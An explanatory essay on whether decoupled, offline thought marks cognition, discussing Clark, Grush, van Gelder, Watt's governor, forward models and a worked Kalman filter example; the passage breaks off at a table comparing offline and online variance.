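# Decoupled Thought as a Criterion for Cognition: Offline Simulation, Forward Models and Adaptive Coupling

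## What does it mean to think without being coupled to the environment?

Decoupled thought is thinking about a situation or an action without sensory or motor contact with it at the time, as in planning next week's journey. Some philosophers and cognitive scientists hold that the capacity for such thought distinguishes cognition from everything else that organisms and machines do. On their view, a system that can only respond to what is in front of it, however skilfully, is not cognitive. Others reject this criterion and count any adaptive engagement of an organism with its surroundings as cognition, even a bacterium swimming towards food.

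Running to catch a high ball in baseball is an example of coupled behaviour. In *Embodiment*, the philosopher Andy Clark (1999) describes research suggesting that the fielder keeps adjusting her run so that the ball seems to move in a straight line across her field of view, without curving towards the ground. If she can keep this up, she will be in the right place when the ball comes down. This method takes less computation than estimating the ball's speed and angle and calculating where it will land.

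A related rule for a ball hit straight at her shows why such rules work. If we ignore air resistance and her height, and she is already standing where the ball will land, the tangent of the angle at which she looks up at it equals gt/2v, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, t is the time since the hit and v is the ball's horizontal speed. The tangent therefore grows at a constant rate. If the ball is going to land in front of her, the growth slows, and she should run in. If it is going to pass over her head, the growth speeds up, and she should back away. She never has to work out the landing point, but she does have to keep the ball in view.

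That evening the same woman sits in her kitchen and works out how to get a sofa through a door. The sofa is in a shop, and the door is in a flat she has visited once. She imagines carrying the sofa in level, decides the arms would catch on the frame, imagines standing it on end, worries about the hall ceiling, and decides to take the legs off. She can't see the sofa or the door while she does this, and nothing she does moves either of them. If the landlord has since fitted a wider door, her reasoning doesn't change, whereas a gust of wind on the ball would have changed the fielder's run within moments.

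Coupling here means continuous two-way influence between a system and its environment. A fielder running to catch a ball has no effect on it until she touches it, but each step changes what she sees, which in turn affects her next step. Processing is online when current input from its target drives it, and offline when it runs without that input. *Embodied, Simulation-Based Cognition* (Kugele, 2023) gives planning, deliberation and mental imagery as examples of offline activity.

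Both terms are relative to a target. The woman in the kitchen is still coupled to her chair and her cup of tea, and decoupled only from the sofa and the door. In *Beyond the Flesh*, Clark (2005) calls this disengagement, meaning reasoning in the absence of what the reasoning is ultimately about, and contrasts the fielder with someone planning next year's family holiday. He also reports a standard reply, that the online/offline division is unclear because nearly everything people do mixes the two. That seems right as a description. A driver steers by the road in front of her while thinking about an exit ten miles away. But we can still ask whether each part of what she is doing would continue without its input, and the steering would not.

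The usual explanation for how an absent sofa can guide the woman's behaviour is that something in her head stands in for it. A representation is an internal state that guides behaviour by standing for something. Tasks about absent, merely possible or highly abstract things seem to need representations, and Clark and Josefa Toribio named such tasks "representation-hungry" problems in 1994. An internal state is decouplable if the system could use it offline, even if it is using it online now. The strict criterion concerns what a system is able to do, so the fielder still counts as a thinker while she runs.

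Philosophers call the condition or conditions that distinguish cognitive processes from all others a mark of the cognitive. In the 1999 article, Clark suggests that the capacity for offline reasoning is a plausible one. He introduces the idea with Brian Cantwell Smith's example of the sunflower, which has states that evolved to vary with the position of the sun. This is adaptive coupling, in which one system has evolved a mechanism for tracking another. Clark doesn't consider it cognitive, partly because the sunflower can follow the sun only while some physical trace of the sun is present. He presents this as a common intuition that he shares, so readers who lack it will want an argument.

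In everyday academic use, "cognition" often means reasoning as opposed to perceiving or feeling. Gough (2023) points out in *Cognitive science meets the mark of the cognitive* that in this debate the word covers at least some perception and emotion. This is partly because the people who named cognitive science wanted a contrast with behaviourism, which confined psychology to observable behaviour, and did not want to exclude emotion from the new field. The strict criterion is therefore more drastic than it may sound, since under it a creature with no capacity for decoupled thought has no cognition of any kind, and even its seeing and smelling do not count.

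Calling something cognitive does not imply that it is conscious. Calvo and Keijzer (2009), in *Cognition in Plants*, separate "cognition" from "mind" because mind may turn out to be limited to humans or to conscious beings, while cognition need not be. Calling a plant or a robot cognitive is a claim about how it produces its behaviour, and leaves open whether it feels anything.

### Why the question arose

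For its first few decades, cognitive science worked without a mark of the cognitive. Researchers studied human reasoning, memory and language, and explained them as computation in which the senses turn stimuli into symbols and rules transform those symbols to produce an action or utterance. In 1967 the psychologist Ulric Neisser defined cognition as, roughly, everything that happens to sensory input as a person transforms, stores and uses it. Calvo and Keijzer remark that tape recorders seem to meet this definition. Its breadth did no harm because the field was studying people rather than such devices.

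Robots built on the same design showed how slow it could be. Shakey, a Stanford Research Institute project from 1966 to 1972, moved among coloured blocks by repeating a cycle in which a camera recorded the scene, a computer built a symbolic model from the images, a planning program combined the model with stored descriptions of the room, and the robot carried out the resulting plan. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition*, some tasks took Shakey days, even though its makers had arranged the room to keep the images simple.

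Rodney Brooks, a roboticist whose papers of the 1980s and early 1990s started much of this debate, built his robot Allen without an internal model of the world. Its sensors fed directly into three behaviour generators. One sent the robot off on a random heading, one steered it towards a chosen target, and one made it stop and turn when something stood in its way. The three competed for control, which produced flexible behaviour that looked purposeful. Brooks explained this by saying that a robot in constant touch with its surroundings can "use the world as its own model". The fielder catches the ball in much the same way.

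Researchers who applied the mathematics of dynamical systems to behaviour made a similar case in the 1990s. Tim van Gelder proposed replacing the computer with James Watt's centrifugal governor as the guiding image of the mind. The governor keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. As the engine speeds up, a pair of spinning balls rises and closes the steam valve; as it slows, the balls fall and the valve opens. No part of the device calculates the difference between actual and desired speed. The governor is a very pure case of coupling because its valve, spindle and balls all change continuously, and the rate of change in each affects the others.

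It is debatable whether such systems do without representations. Allen's layers send one another signals that one could read as "go ahead" or "stop", and some authors find representations even in the governor, so the answer depends largely on which theory of representation one adopts. The more serious difficulty, and I think the first a reader will notice, is how much the approach can explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the examples of thinking about unicorns and about what would happen if one sawed through a tree in a certain direction. Nobody can use the world as a model in these cases, because unicorns don't exist and the tree hasn't been cut.

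If Brooks was right about a large class of skilled behaviour, two opposite conclusions are possible. One is that cognition does not need internal models, so it makes sense to look for it wherever organisms sense and act. Calvo and Keijzer follow this reasoning to bacteria and plants. It has also produced a literature on minimal cognition, the simplest form of behaviour or organisation that deserves to be called cognitive. Brancazio, Segundo-Ortin and McGivern report in *Approaching Minimal Cognition* that some authors place its start at life itself, others at coordinated sensing and moving, and others at the first nervous systems. The other conclusion is that skilled behaviour is not enough for cognition, which begins only where a system can no longer consult the world. More facts about Allen would not decide between these conclusions, since both sides can agree on how Allen works.

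### Four things that pass for decoupling

The strict view needs a more precise description of decoupling than "works without current input". Calvo and Keijzer credit the bacterium *E. coli* with some offline capacity because it compares the current concentration of a chemical with the concentration a moment ago. This is very different from the example of the woman and her sofa. The term "decoupling" is used for at least four abilities, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

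The delayed response is the least demanding form of decoupling. Contact with a thing leaves a memory trace, which guides behaviour after the contact has ended. Someone puts a glass of water on the bedside table, turns off the lamp, and a few minutes later reaches for the glass in the dark. He cannot see it, but his memory of where it was is enough to guide his hand. The bacterium's comparison is also a delayed response, though the delay is much shorter.

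Timed anticipation depends on an internal clock, which, unlike a bare trace, prepares an organism for something that has not happened yet. An office worker gets hungry shortly before her usual lunch hour, even in a room without windows. Calvo and Keijzer's example is *Lavatera cretica*, a plant whose leaves turn during the night to face the coming sunrise, and keep doing so for several days when experimenters prevent them from tracking the sun. But a clock prepares the organism only for the event that past cycles have set it to. If the office worker's lunch moves to three o'clock, she still gets hungry at noon, at least for the first few days.

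In prediction during an ongoing action, by contrast, the target is present. When a man lifts a nearly empty milk carton that he believes is full, it shoots upwards because his nervous system set the force of the lift for the weight it predicted. On an influential account, such predictions come from a forward model, an internal process that takes a copy of the motor command and predicts the resulting state or sensation. The prediction runs slightly ahead of the senses, which then correct it, so the lift as a whole is online. The example matters to this debate because the predictive machinery might be decouplable, meaning that it could also run when there is no carton and no lift.

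Comparing alternatives before acting requires more than any of these. The system must consider at least two possible actions, predict the result of each, and choose between them based on those predictions. The woman with the sofa does this, and so does a man who thinks through two ways home before he leaves work, remembers that a football match ends at five, and takes the longer road to avoid the stadium. What he expected on the shorter route explains his choice, even though he didn't drive it. The reach for the glass and the hunger before lunch don't involve a rejected option of this kind.

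The strict criterion requires this comparison of alternatives. A quick reader can miss this in Clark's 1999 phrase, reasoning in the absence of that which our thoughts concern. Absence alone would admit the example of the glass in the dark, so the stricter requirement comes mostly from the word "reasoning". In practice, the four abilities can look alike from outside. An animal that goes straight to hidden food may be following a trace, or it may have weighed two hiding places and picked the better one, and an observer can't tell which by watching it walk there.

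### Trying things out in the head

The idea that thinking is a safe way of trying things out is older than any of these robots. In *The Nature of Explanation*, the Cambridge psychologist Kenneth Craik (1943) compared thought to an engineer's model, which lets engineers test whether a bridge will bear a train without building the bridge. An organism that carried a "small-scale model" of the world and of its own possible actions could try out alternatives, pick the best, and react to situations before they arose. The model need not look like its object. Kelvin's tide predictor, a set of pulleys on levers, reproduced the rise and fall of the tide by adding oscillations together. Craik's list of benefits does not separate comparing alternatives from simpler kinds of anticipation, and he died at 31, before he could develop the idea in any detail (Williams, 2017).

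In *The Role of Language in Intelligence*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1994) argues that testing actions internally lets a creature reject the worst options before it acts. Creatures he calls Skinnerian, after the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, try one action after another in the world and repeat what works, which is a good method unless an early mistake kills them. "Popperian creatures" select among the options first. They are named after Karl Popper, who remarked that this arrangement "permits our hypotheses to die in our stead". Dennett argues that such a creature needs some kind of inner environment, with enough information about the outer one that the actions it favours are mostly those the real world would favour too. This inner environment cannot be a literal replica of the outer one, and anyone who attributes one to a creature must explain, without appealing to miracles, how the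 information got there and how it selects among actions.

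## Why make decoupled thought a requirement for cognition?

Craik and Dennett explain why testing actions internally is useful, but that does not make it a requirement for cognition. Colour vision is also useful, and nobody concludes that a colour-blind animal has no cognition. In the 1990s, during a dispute about representation, Clark, Toribio and the philosopher Rick Grush supplied most of the argument for making internal testing a requirement. Their opponents took Brooks's robots and Watt's governor as signs that cognition might not need internal representations. Clark, Toribio and Grush replied by asking which kinds of behaviour had made anyone believe in such representations in the first place.

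Pieced together from several texts, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An internal state is a representation in the full sense only if the system could use it to guide appropriate behaviour while the thing it stands for is absent.
2. Some tasks concern things that are absent, merely possible or non-existent, and a system can manage them only by using states of this kind.
3. The ability to manage such tasks, and especially to consider several actions before taking one, separates cognition from other adaptive behaviour.
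4. Therefore a system is cognitive only if it has decouplable internal states and can use them offline to compare options.

The first premise goes back to John Haugeland, who described representations as stand-ins in *Representational Genera* (1991). Chemero and Eck, in *An Exploration of Representational Complexity Via Coupled Oscillator Systems*, reproduce Clark's summary of the condition. The system must coordinate its behaviour with features of the environment that are not always "reliably present" to it. Something else must stand in for those features and guide what the system does. The stand-in must also belong to a general scheme in which related states could stand in for related things. A knot tied in a handkerchief as a reminder to buy stamps fails this last requirement, because no other way of tying it would have meant envelopes. Haugeland spent little more than a page on this and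 called his remarks "dogmatic and sketchy", yet many later writers treated them as a definition.

The second premise comes from Clark and Toribio's work on representation-hungry problems in *Doing Without Representing?* (1994). Clark (1998), in *Embodiment and the Philosophy of Mind*, gives dreaming, mental arithmetic and counting the windows of one's old house from memory as examples. The 1994 paper also included tasks where everything relevant is in view but no simple physical feature marks the property that matters. Someone picking out the stolen goods in a room can see every object, but stolen goods share no colour or shape. The argument about cognition uses only the tasks about absent things, so it applies to fewer tasks than the idea of representation-hunger does.

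This premise could be false. As Clark says, nobody disputes that people think about absent friends and possible futures. The dispute is over whether they do so using identifiable inner states that stand in for those things. *Computational Thinkers*, a set of lecture slides based on Clark and Grush's work, allows that people might manage without decouplable inner stand-ins, and some enactivists think they do.

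The clearest source for the third premise is a definition that Grush published in 1997, which the slides quote. He wrote that cognitive agents are exactly those that can "selectively couple to either the 'real' environment or to an environment model" to reason about what would happen if they acted. The word "exactly" makes this ability both necessary and sufficient for cognition. Grush added that the model is "perhaps internally supported", which allows for models outside the head. For example, an architect who slides cardboard furniture around a floor plan is coupled to such a model.

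The argument depends mostly on the third premise. If cognition just is the ability to deal with absent and possible things, then it requires decoupled thought, whatever anyone discovers about representation. The other premises describe the internal processes this ability must involve. Someone who regards bacteria as cognitive can accept all of that description and still reject the conclusion, because she disagrees about what cognition is.

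Clark offers some support for this premise beyond the shared intuition about sunflowers. Philosophers have long held that cognition involves a relation to an intentional object, meaning whatever a thought is about, and such an object may be absent or may not exist. For example, someone can look for a lost key that has been melted down. A sunflower cannot track a missing sun in this way. However, this philosophical tradition took human thought as its main example.

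### Why the argument starts with reaching for things

Clark explains why it would have been a mistake to begin a defence of internal models with chess or holiday planning, where the case for them is easiest. Sceptics such as van Gelder had argued that the idea of one thing representing another is too one-sided for systems that continuously affect each other, such as two good ballroom dancers, whose movements shape each other's at every moment. Clark replied that in all such examples the relevant thing is present throughout, so they don't call for internal stand-ins. But the sceptics could answer that planning and mental arithmetic are only a small part of intelligent behaviour, and that most of it is much more like dancing. A defence built on chess would only have confirmed the suspicion that internal models matter in a few unusual activities.

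Clark and Grush therefore looked for an internal stand-in in fast bodily skill, the kind of case the sceptics favour, and chose reaching. To move an arm smoothly, the brain needs proprioceptive feedback, which is signals about the arm's position. Experimenters have measured how long this feedback takes to affect movement by disrupting it with vibrators strapped to people's tendons and timing how long the arm movement takes to change. Clark reports a delay of 200 to 500 milliseconds. Yet within the first 70 milliseconds of a reach, people make corrections that appear to depend on feedback, before any feedback from that movement could have had an effect.

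Engineers who run chemical plants have a similar problem, because by the time a sensor registers that a reaction has gone wrong, it may be too late to add the right chemical. They commonly add a forward model, which Grush calls an emulator, so that the controller can use predicted feedback until the real signal arrives. If the brain contains such a circuit, it can use the circuit as a stand-in for the arm to improve ordinary, real-time action.

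In his 1995 dissertation, Grush conjectured that the same circuit could also support thinking. If it ran while the arm stayed still, its predictions would amount to imagined movement. Grush later developed this into a theory that imagery is produced by running an emulator offline. Clark calls the resulting position "minimal Cartesianism". On this view, evolution shaped the brain for acting in real time, and detached thought originated in the machinery for doing so. In *Towards a Cognitive Robotics* (1999), Clark and Grush named their version Minimal Robust Representationalism.

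This answers part of the sceptical case. The emulator doesn't require a language of inner symbols or a detailed picture of the whole scene, and sceptics can describe it with the same differential equations they use for other coupled systems. They might still ask what the word "representation" adds to the equations. According to *Computational Thinkers*, it helps explain why the circuit is built as it is. In some simple simulated emulators, one unit tracks the angle of the elbow, and knowing this helps us understand its connections to the other units. Treating the unit's activity as a representation also tells us which other mechanisms could do the same job, including a look-up table. Gallagher, in *Are minimal representations still representations?*, argues instead that the various minimal notions of representation do not apply to action itself, and that an account in terms of self-organising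 dynamic systems is better.

Chemero and Eck's more damaging objection is that an arm in the middle of a reach is not absent. They split the phrase "not always reliably present" into three questions, which are whether the internal state is in constant causal contact with its target, whether the target is absent (has no local effects while the state is there), and whether the state is appropriate or the result of a malfunction. A man who mistakes a coat on a door for a burglar has lost contact with any real burglar, but only because he has made a mistake. When he thinks about his grandmother, who lives in another town, she is absent and nothing has gone wrong. An emulator in use during a reach fits neither case, because it loses contact with the arm for a fraction of a second but predicts correctly, and the arm is there all along.

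Chemero and Eck illustrate the difference with oscillators, which are devices or circuits that produce a repeating rhythm. A child's swing keeps moving after the pushes stop, but it soon drifts back to its own natural rhythm and no longer matches that of the pushes. Building something that stays accurate without input is much harder than building something that just keeps going. An adaptive oscillator can keep a beat after the sound has ended, although Chemero and Eck consider the known designs biologically implausible. They also describe an emulator as little more than a mechanism in constant contact with its stimulus, plus a learned delay. That seems too dismissive, since a delayed copy reproduces what has already happened, while an emulator predicts what is about to happen. But they are right that predicting what a present arm will do next is different from thinking about something that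 isn't there.

So reaching involves a state that may be decouplable, depending on whether the circuit can also run with the arm at rest, but reaching alone is not an example of decoupled thought. *Computational Thinkers* concedes that a forward model that could only ever run just ahead of the action might count as a representation, but it places the interesting division where offline imagery and planning become possible. By that standard, an animal that could use its forward models only while moving would not count as cognitive, however good those models were.

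It is also unclear how much thinking this machinery could support. Clark gives the example of considering whether American gun manufacturers should be liable for knowingly making more guns than the legal market could absorb. Simulating movements and sensations doesn't seem enough for reasoning about liability and acceptable risk. In his 1998 paper, Clark suggests that public language, whose symbols are not tied to any particular action, helps people reason about such things. If so, emulation shows at most how decoupled thought could begin.

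### Three claims to keep apart

Three claims are easy to confuse: that representation requires decouplability, that cognition requires representation, and that cognition requires using internal states offline. Different texts support each claim, and one can accept any of them without the others.

Clark and Grush require decouplability only of what they call "full-blooded" representations. In a passage Chemero and Eck quote from the manuscript, a creature has such representations if and only if it contains identifiable states or processes whose function is to act as "decouplable surrogates" for particular things, usually outside the nervous system. Two years earlier, in *Being There* (1997), Clark had denied that representations must be decouplable. His example was a group of neurons in the rat's posterior parietal cortex that carry information about the direction the animal's head is facing.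 Nothing suggests that these neurons could function without a constant stream of signals from the body, yet he thought it useful to call them representations.

He later dealt with the conflict by distinguishing weak from strong stand-ins. In the 1998 version, a weak stand-in carries information about something and helps control behaviour, while a strong one can also guide appropriate behaviour when that thing is absent or doesn't exist. The rat's neurons are weak stand-ins. This distinction is more a change of vocabulary than a discovery, and it leaves little support for the unqualified claim that all representation requires decouplability. The philosopher Michael Wheeler, who has worked on minimal representation for years, rejects that claim and says the relationship between the two ideas "seems to get murkier every time I think about it".

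*Computational Thinkers* claims that cognition requires representation, saying that the two "go hand in hand". In *Anti-representationalism*, Kirchhoff (2011) defends a similar claim, arguing that we need representational explanations to distinguish intentional, autonomous activity from activity that is merely reactive and dictated by the situation. The claim that cognition requires representation does not by itself imply that it requires offline thought. If weak stand-ins are enough for representation, a rat running a maze has representations in its head-direction neurons, even if it never plans a route.

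The requirement of offline use comes from the closing conditions of Clark and Grush's 1999 paper, reproduced in Baxter's *What does Cognitive Robotics mean?* (2007). Cognizers must show a capacity for "environmentally decoupled thought and the contemplation of options". Because the condition requires only a capacity, the fielder from the first section remains a cognizer while she runs. But another sentence in the same passage describes truly cognitive *phenomena* as those that involve offline reasoning, and by that description her run for the ball is not a cognitive phenomenon. The two statements are compatible because the first is about creatures and the second is about episodes in their lives, but confusing them leads to misjudging what the criterion excludes.

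A system can also have a good internal model without being able to use it offline. A nervous system might contain an excellent model of the arm but have no way to run it without sending commands to the muscles, just as a car engine without a clutch can't turn without moving the wheels. Clark and Grush's criterion requires both the model and the ability to run it offline.

In the conditions Baxter quotes, they also require "fluent, coupled real-world action-taking" as a necessary component of cognition, and offline reasoning has to be able to improve it. Summaries of their view tend to drop this requirement. A program that only plays chess therefore fails, however far ahead it looks. The quoted conditions do not settle whether a person who becomes completely paralysed and spends the day planning a novel also fails, since she no longer has any fluent bodily action to improve. *Computational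 Thinkers* explains the importance of coupling by saying that engagement with the world gives inner models their content. If that is the reason, her years of acting before the paralysis should be enough.

Clark and Grush concluded that a robotics that deserves the name "cognitive" should study "Cartesian Agents", their term for agents that meet both conditions. They did not want to return to the chess and mental arithmetic of early cognitive science. Motor emulation appealed to them because a roboticist could start with the control of an arm and work up to an agent that thinks about its world.

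### Testing the argument on Watt's governor

Watt's governor makes a good test because everyone agrees how it works and nobody supposes that it plans. Its behaviour also has an exact description. Let θ be the angle between the arms and the spindle, and ω the speed of the engine. Van Gelder's equation for the arms is

θ″ = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − rθ′

where n is a constant for the gearing between engine and spindle, g is the acceleration due to gravity, l is the length of the arms and r is a constant for friction at the hinges. One prime marks the rate of change of the angle, and two mark its acceleration. The first term on the right is the outward effect of the spinning, the second is the pull of the balls' weight, and the third is friction. Another equation gives the change in engine speed, which depends partly on how far the valve is open and therefore on θ. Each variable appears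 in the equation for the other, which is what coupling amounts to in mathematical terms.

Van Gelder (1995) considered it tempting but misleading to say that the angle of the arms represents the engine's speed. He argued, among other things, that talk of representation has no explanatory use here because the two equations already account for everything the governor does. Bechtel (2011) examines this argument in detail in *Representing Time of Day in Circadian Clocks*.

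Van Gelder also argued that the correlation between angle and speed is too subtle to call representation. When the arms have settled, θ′ and θ″ are both zero, and for arms that have swung outwards the equation reduces to cos θ = g/(ln²ω²). Each speed then has its own angle, so an observer could work out one from the other. But when the load on the engine suddenly changes, the arms take time to adjust, and in the meantime the same angle can occur at different speeds. This argument is not very persuasive, because many ordinary indicators lag. A kitchen thermometer just out of the oven shows the wrong temperature for a while, but we still say that it represents temperature, although inaccurately.

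Bechtel agrees with van Gelder that the governor is a better guide to cognitive systems than the digital computer but, unlike him, thinks the governor contains a representation. The valve has to open and close according to the engine's speed, but the speed can't move it directly. Watt added the spindle arms because they turn speed into an angle, which the linkage can use to move the valve. Treating the angle as a representation of speed explains why the arms are there, while the equations describe how the quantities change together. Bechtel extends this reasoning to every control system. He argues that a controller can regulate something only if its internal operations carry information about it, and that these operations are representations even when the information is wrong. He also thinks their history doesn't matter, so a controller that arose by chance would have representations too.

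If he is right, the governor has a representation that it can never use offline. If the drive to the spindle breaks, the arms drop and the valve opens wide, however fast the engine is running. The arms still control the valve, but they can't guide it appropriately in the absence of what they represent. Requiring a cognitive system to have representations would then exclude very little, since every thermostat and float valve would qualify.

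The governor fails the criterion whether or not van Gelder is right that it has no representations, because it cannot try out a valve setting without moving the valve. Clark and Grush therefore had good reason to base their criterion on offline use, since representation alone could not have made the distinction they wanted. As Clark pointed out, the governor's task never seemed to need representations, so its success is no evidence about whether planning a holiday needs them. Van Gelder himself claimed only that cognition might involve no internal representations, and he allowed that they might instead take an unfamiliar form.

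### Does the criterion build in the human case?

Grush defended the wider outlook in *In Defense of Some "Cartesian" Assumptions Concerning the Brain and Its Operation* (2003). "Cartesian" here refers to the idea that thinking goes on inside an agent and is about a world outside it, not to an immaterial soul. One of his targets was Haugeland, whose later work argued that brain, body and world exchange information so densely that the brain is not a separate component in intelligent activity. Grush replied that this argument, like the dynamical case against representation, relies on a simple picture of motor control in which the brain issues a command, waits for feedback and corrects the error. If the brain also runs emulators, even a quick reach involves inner models distinct from the arm and its surroundings. This is a serious defence of inner models, but it doesn't show that a creature without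 them lacks cognition.

Critics suspect that requiring decoupled thought means taking human beings as the standard. Calvo and Keijzer argue that cognitive science began with human reasoning and then judged every other creature by it. They object that the supposedly simple behaviour of other organisms is extremely hard to reproduce in robots, and that a single boundary puts nematodes and octopuses in the same category. They add that perception, memory and action occur throughout the animal kingdom and beyond, and that a sharp division obscures how complex cognition could have evolved from simpler forms. In their account, offline control extends cognition already present in online perception and action.

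These objections do not all count equally against Clark and Grush, who never described coupled behaviour as simple and made it a condition of cognition. Their emulator also provides a gradual evolutionary route to decoupled thought, since a circuit for smoother reaching acquires a second use. The objection about perception and memory is harder to answer. Most cognitive scientists treat seeing and remembering as clear examples of cognition, and an animal might do both without ever weighing options. The criterion has to deny that this animal's seeing is cognitive, so it seems to define something other than what most cognitive scientists call cognition. Lyon and Keijzer would begin with what cognition does for living things. They describe it as a biological function that enables an organism to find its way in a niche it partly creates, and this description does not single out planning.

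On the other hand, the criterion does not mention human beings, and Calvo himself once used a version of it to argue for cognition in plants. *Calvo on Cognitivism in Plants?* (2011) quotes a 2007 passage in which he places the border of cognition at offline competence and writes that the states of a merely reactive system vary continuously with states outside it. He concluded that the leaves of *Lavatera cretica* are on the cognitive side of this border, because they turn towards the coming sunrise at night. He could reach this conclusion only because his version doesn't require a system to contemplate options, and there is no sign that the leaves do so.

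Any bias towards the human case must therefore lie in that extra requirement. The requirement marks a real difference, since a system that compares actions can cope with situations its clock didn't prepare it for, and experiments could show which animals have this ability. It is much less clear why this difference, of all those between a bacterium and a person, should decide what counts as cognition. The appeal to intentional objects doesn't settle the question, because a theorist who started from bacteria would have no reason to accept that tradition as a guide.

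Even *Computational Thinkers* ends with an alternative that does not make decoupled thought a requirement for cognition. In this alternative, cognition requires computation over stand-ins in an autonomous, goal-driven system for which things can go well or badly. Only the cognitive agents that also reason offline have "mental lives".

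## How does a forward model work, and how can it run offline?

*The emulation theory of representation* (Grush, 2004) sets out in full Grush's theory that imagery comes from running a forward model offline. The journal printed the article with thirty commentaries and his reply. The reasons for having a forward model are clearest in a controller without one.

### Acting on late information

Suppose a controller has to bring a hand to a cup 20 cm away. Ten times a second, it compares the hand's position with the cup's and sends a command that moves the hand by half the difference. This is feedback control. If signals from the hand arrive at once, the hand moves to 10 cm, then 15, then 17.5, and settles at the cup. But if they arrive 300 milliseconds late, which is within the range Clark reports for the arm, the first four commands all depend on the hand's starting position. Each one moves the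 hand another 10 cm, so the hand is 20 cm past the cup by the time the first signal showing movement arrives.

Feed-forward control avoids the delay by working out the whole series of commands in advance and sending them without waiting for feedback, so it cannot correct the error if someone knocks the arm. Researchers have long disputed which of these schemes the brain uses for quick reaches. Grush (2002) argues in *An introduction to the main principles of emulation* that the evidence fits neither. People who get no feedback from their limbs, or cannot see them, still move the hand most of the way to a target fairly accurately and have trouble mainly at the end. Feed-forward control would explain this but not the early corrections that Clark reports, and feedback from the limb arrives too late to explain those corrections.

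With a forward model, the controller can use predictions instead. In the cup example, the model receives a copy of the command to the muscles, called an efference copy, and predicts after the first command that the hand is at 10 cm. The controller therefore commands a movement of 5 cm next, and the hand settles at the cup as if there were no delay.

A forward model predicts the next state from the current state and a command. If a hand is at 10 cm and the command is +2 cm, it predicts 12 cm. An inverse model computes the command needed to reach a goal, so for a hand at 10 cm that should be at 12 cm, it gives +2 cm. The controller acts as an inverse model, while the body turns commands into movements. Many commands can achieve the same goal, which is a difficulty for inverse models but not for forward models. Ramesh Balasubramaniam's commentary on Grush gives the example of someone who leans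 forward while reaching. The hand follows its usual path, but the joints of the arm rotate differently. He takes this as an objection to internal models in general, but it counts mainly against inverse ones, because a particular command sent to an arm in a particular posture has only one result, apart from noise.

The forward model matters more than the inverse model for decoupled thought, because comparing two ways of reaching for a cup requires predicting the outcome of each. An inverse model can supply a command for reaching the cup, but it does not predict that the elbow will knock over the teapot on the way.

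A forward model converts an efference copy, which is a copy of a motor command, into a prediction of what the animal will sense. Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt used the efference copy in 1950 to explain how animals distinguish the effects of their own movements from changes in the world. When a fly turns, the scene slips across its eyes much as it would if a gust of wind had turned the fly, but the fly should steer back only in the second case. Von Holst and Mittelstaedt compared the copy to a photographic negative that cancels the incoming image. But as Barbara Webb points out in her commentary, a command to the wing muscles has a different format from an image on the eye. The copy can cancel the image only after a forward model has converted the command into the same format.

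### Combining prediction with sensation

Predictions go wrong when a muscle twitches or someone bumps the table, and the senses are imprecise as well as late. The Kalman filter, which engineers have used since the 1960s, combines predictions with sensory measurements. Grush uses vectors and matrices to present it for systems with many variables, and describes in words how it weighs prediction against sensation. A single variable, such as the distance of a hand along a table, is enough to show the calculation.

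Let x be the current estimate of the hand's position and P its variance, which measures how uncertain the estimate is. The command moves the hand by u, and unpredictable disturbances, called process noise, add Q to the variance. The prediction, marked here with a prime, is

x′ = x + u

P′ = P + Q

The senses then supply a reading z, whose noise has variance R. The difference between reading and prediction, z − x′, shows how far the prediction seems to be off. The filter applies only a fraction of this difference as a correction, because some of it may come from the sensor. That fraction is the gain, K:

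K = P′ / (P′ + R)

The corrected estimate and its variance, which replace the old x and P, are

x = x′ + K(z − x′)

P = (1 − K)P′

The gain is chosen to make the new estimate as accurate as possible. The error in the new estimate is (1 − K) times the error in the prediction plus K times the error in the reading. If these two errors are independent, the variance of the new estimate is (1 − K)²P′ + K²R, and the formula for the gain gives the value of K that minimizes it.

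Suppose the estimate puts the hand at 10 cm with variance 1. The command is +2 cm and process noise adds 1 to the variance, so the prediction is 12 cm with variance 2. The sensor then reads 13 cm, with a noise variance of 2. The gain is 2/(2 + 2) = 0.5, the new estimate is 12 + 0.5 × (13 − 12) = 12.5 cm, and its variance is 0.5 × 2 = 1. The new estimate is halfway between the prediction and the reading because the two are equally reliable, and it is more reliable than either alone. If the noise variance were 6, as might happen in poor light, the gain would drop to 0.25 and the estimate would be 12.25 cm.

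Both simpler schemes are limiting cases of this one. If the gain is 1, the estimate always equals the latest reading, and the controller uses pure feedback. If the gain is 0, the controller depends entirely on its own predictions.

This calculation assumes that the reading arrives at once. In her commentary, Margaret Wilson notes that the model is supposed to save time, whereas comparing and correcting add processing stages. One solution is to compare a late reading with the prediction for the moment it describes, and then apply the commands sent since. If the reading of 13 cm arrives after three more commands of +2, the model corrects its old estimate to 12.5 and adds 6 to get a present estimate of 18.5. To apply the later commands, it has to use each prediction as the starting point for the next, with no correction in between. A model that handles long delays this way therefore already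 does much of what imagining a movement would require, though only for a fraction of a second.

### Does the brain work like this?

The main experiment Grush cites is from 1995, when Daniel Wolpert and colleagues asked people to move a hand without seeing it and then estimate where it was. People overestimated how far the hand had moved. The error grew with the duration of the movement, up to about one second, and then shrank. A Kalman filter would produce this pattern because its early estimates depend almost entirely on predictions, so any bias in them accumulates until feedback from the arm begins to correct it. Wolpert's team argued that neither predictions alone nor feedback alone would make the error rise and then fall.

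Mark Latash and Anatol Feldman deny that these results require a forward model. In their commentary, they argue that the brain sets the muscle lengths at which reflexes start to resist stretching, and that the limb then moves until muscles, reflexes and load balance one another. On this account, the brain does not calculate forces or joint angles. They consider the comparison with robots misleading because muscles behave like springs, and the nervous system can use this springiness instead of predicting and correcting for it.

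Grush replies that Latash and Feldman's theory is compatible with his. Someone who sets a thermostat leaves the details to the heating system, but has to go back and turn the dial if the room gets too warm. Similarly, reflexes in the spinal cord can hold an arm steady but can't detect whether the finger is pointing at a particular star. The brain needs vision for that, and because vision can be late or imprecise, a forward model would help whatever form the commands take. This shows that a forward model would be useful to a brain that works as Latash and Feldman describe, but not that such a brain has one. Grush also says that emulators are unlikely to play much part in ordinary walking or chewing.

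### Disconnecting the model from the body

The filter can be used to imagine movement if the commands do not move the muscles and the gain is zero, which stops the senses from affecting the estimate. In the example, the hand starts at 10 cm with variance 1, and the controller issues three commands of +2 cm.

| | Predicted position offline (cm) | Variance offline | Variance online, after each reading |
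|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| After one command | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| After two commands | 14 | 3 | 1 |
| After three commands | 16 | 4 | 1 |

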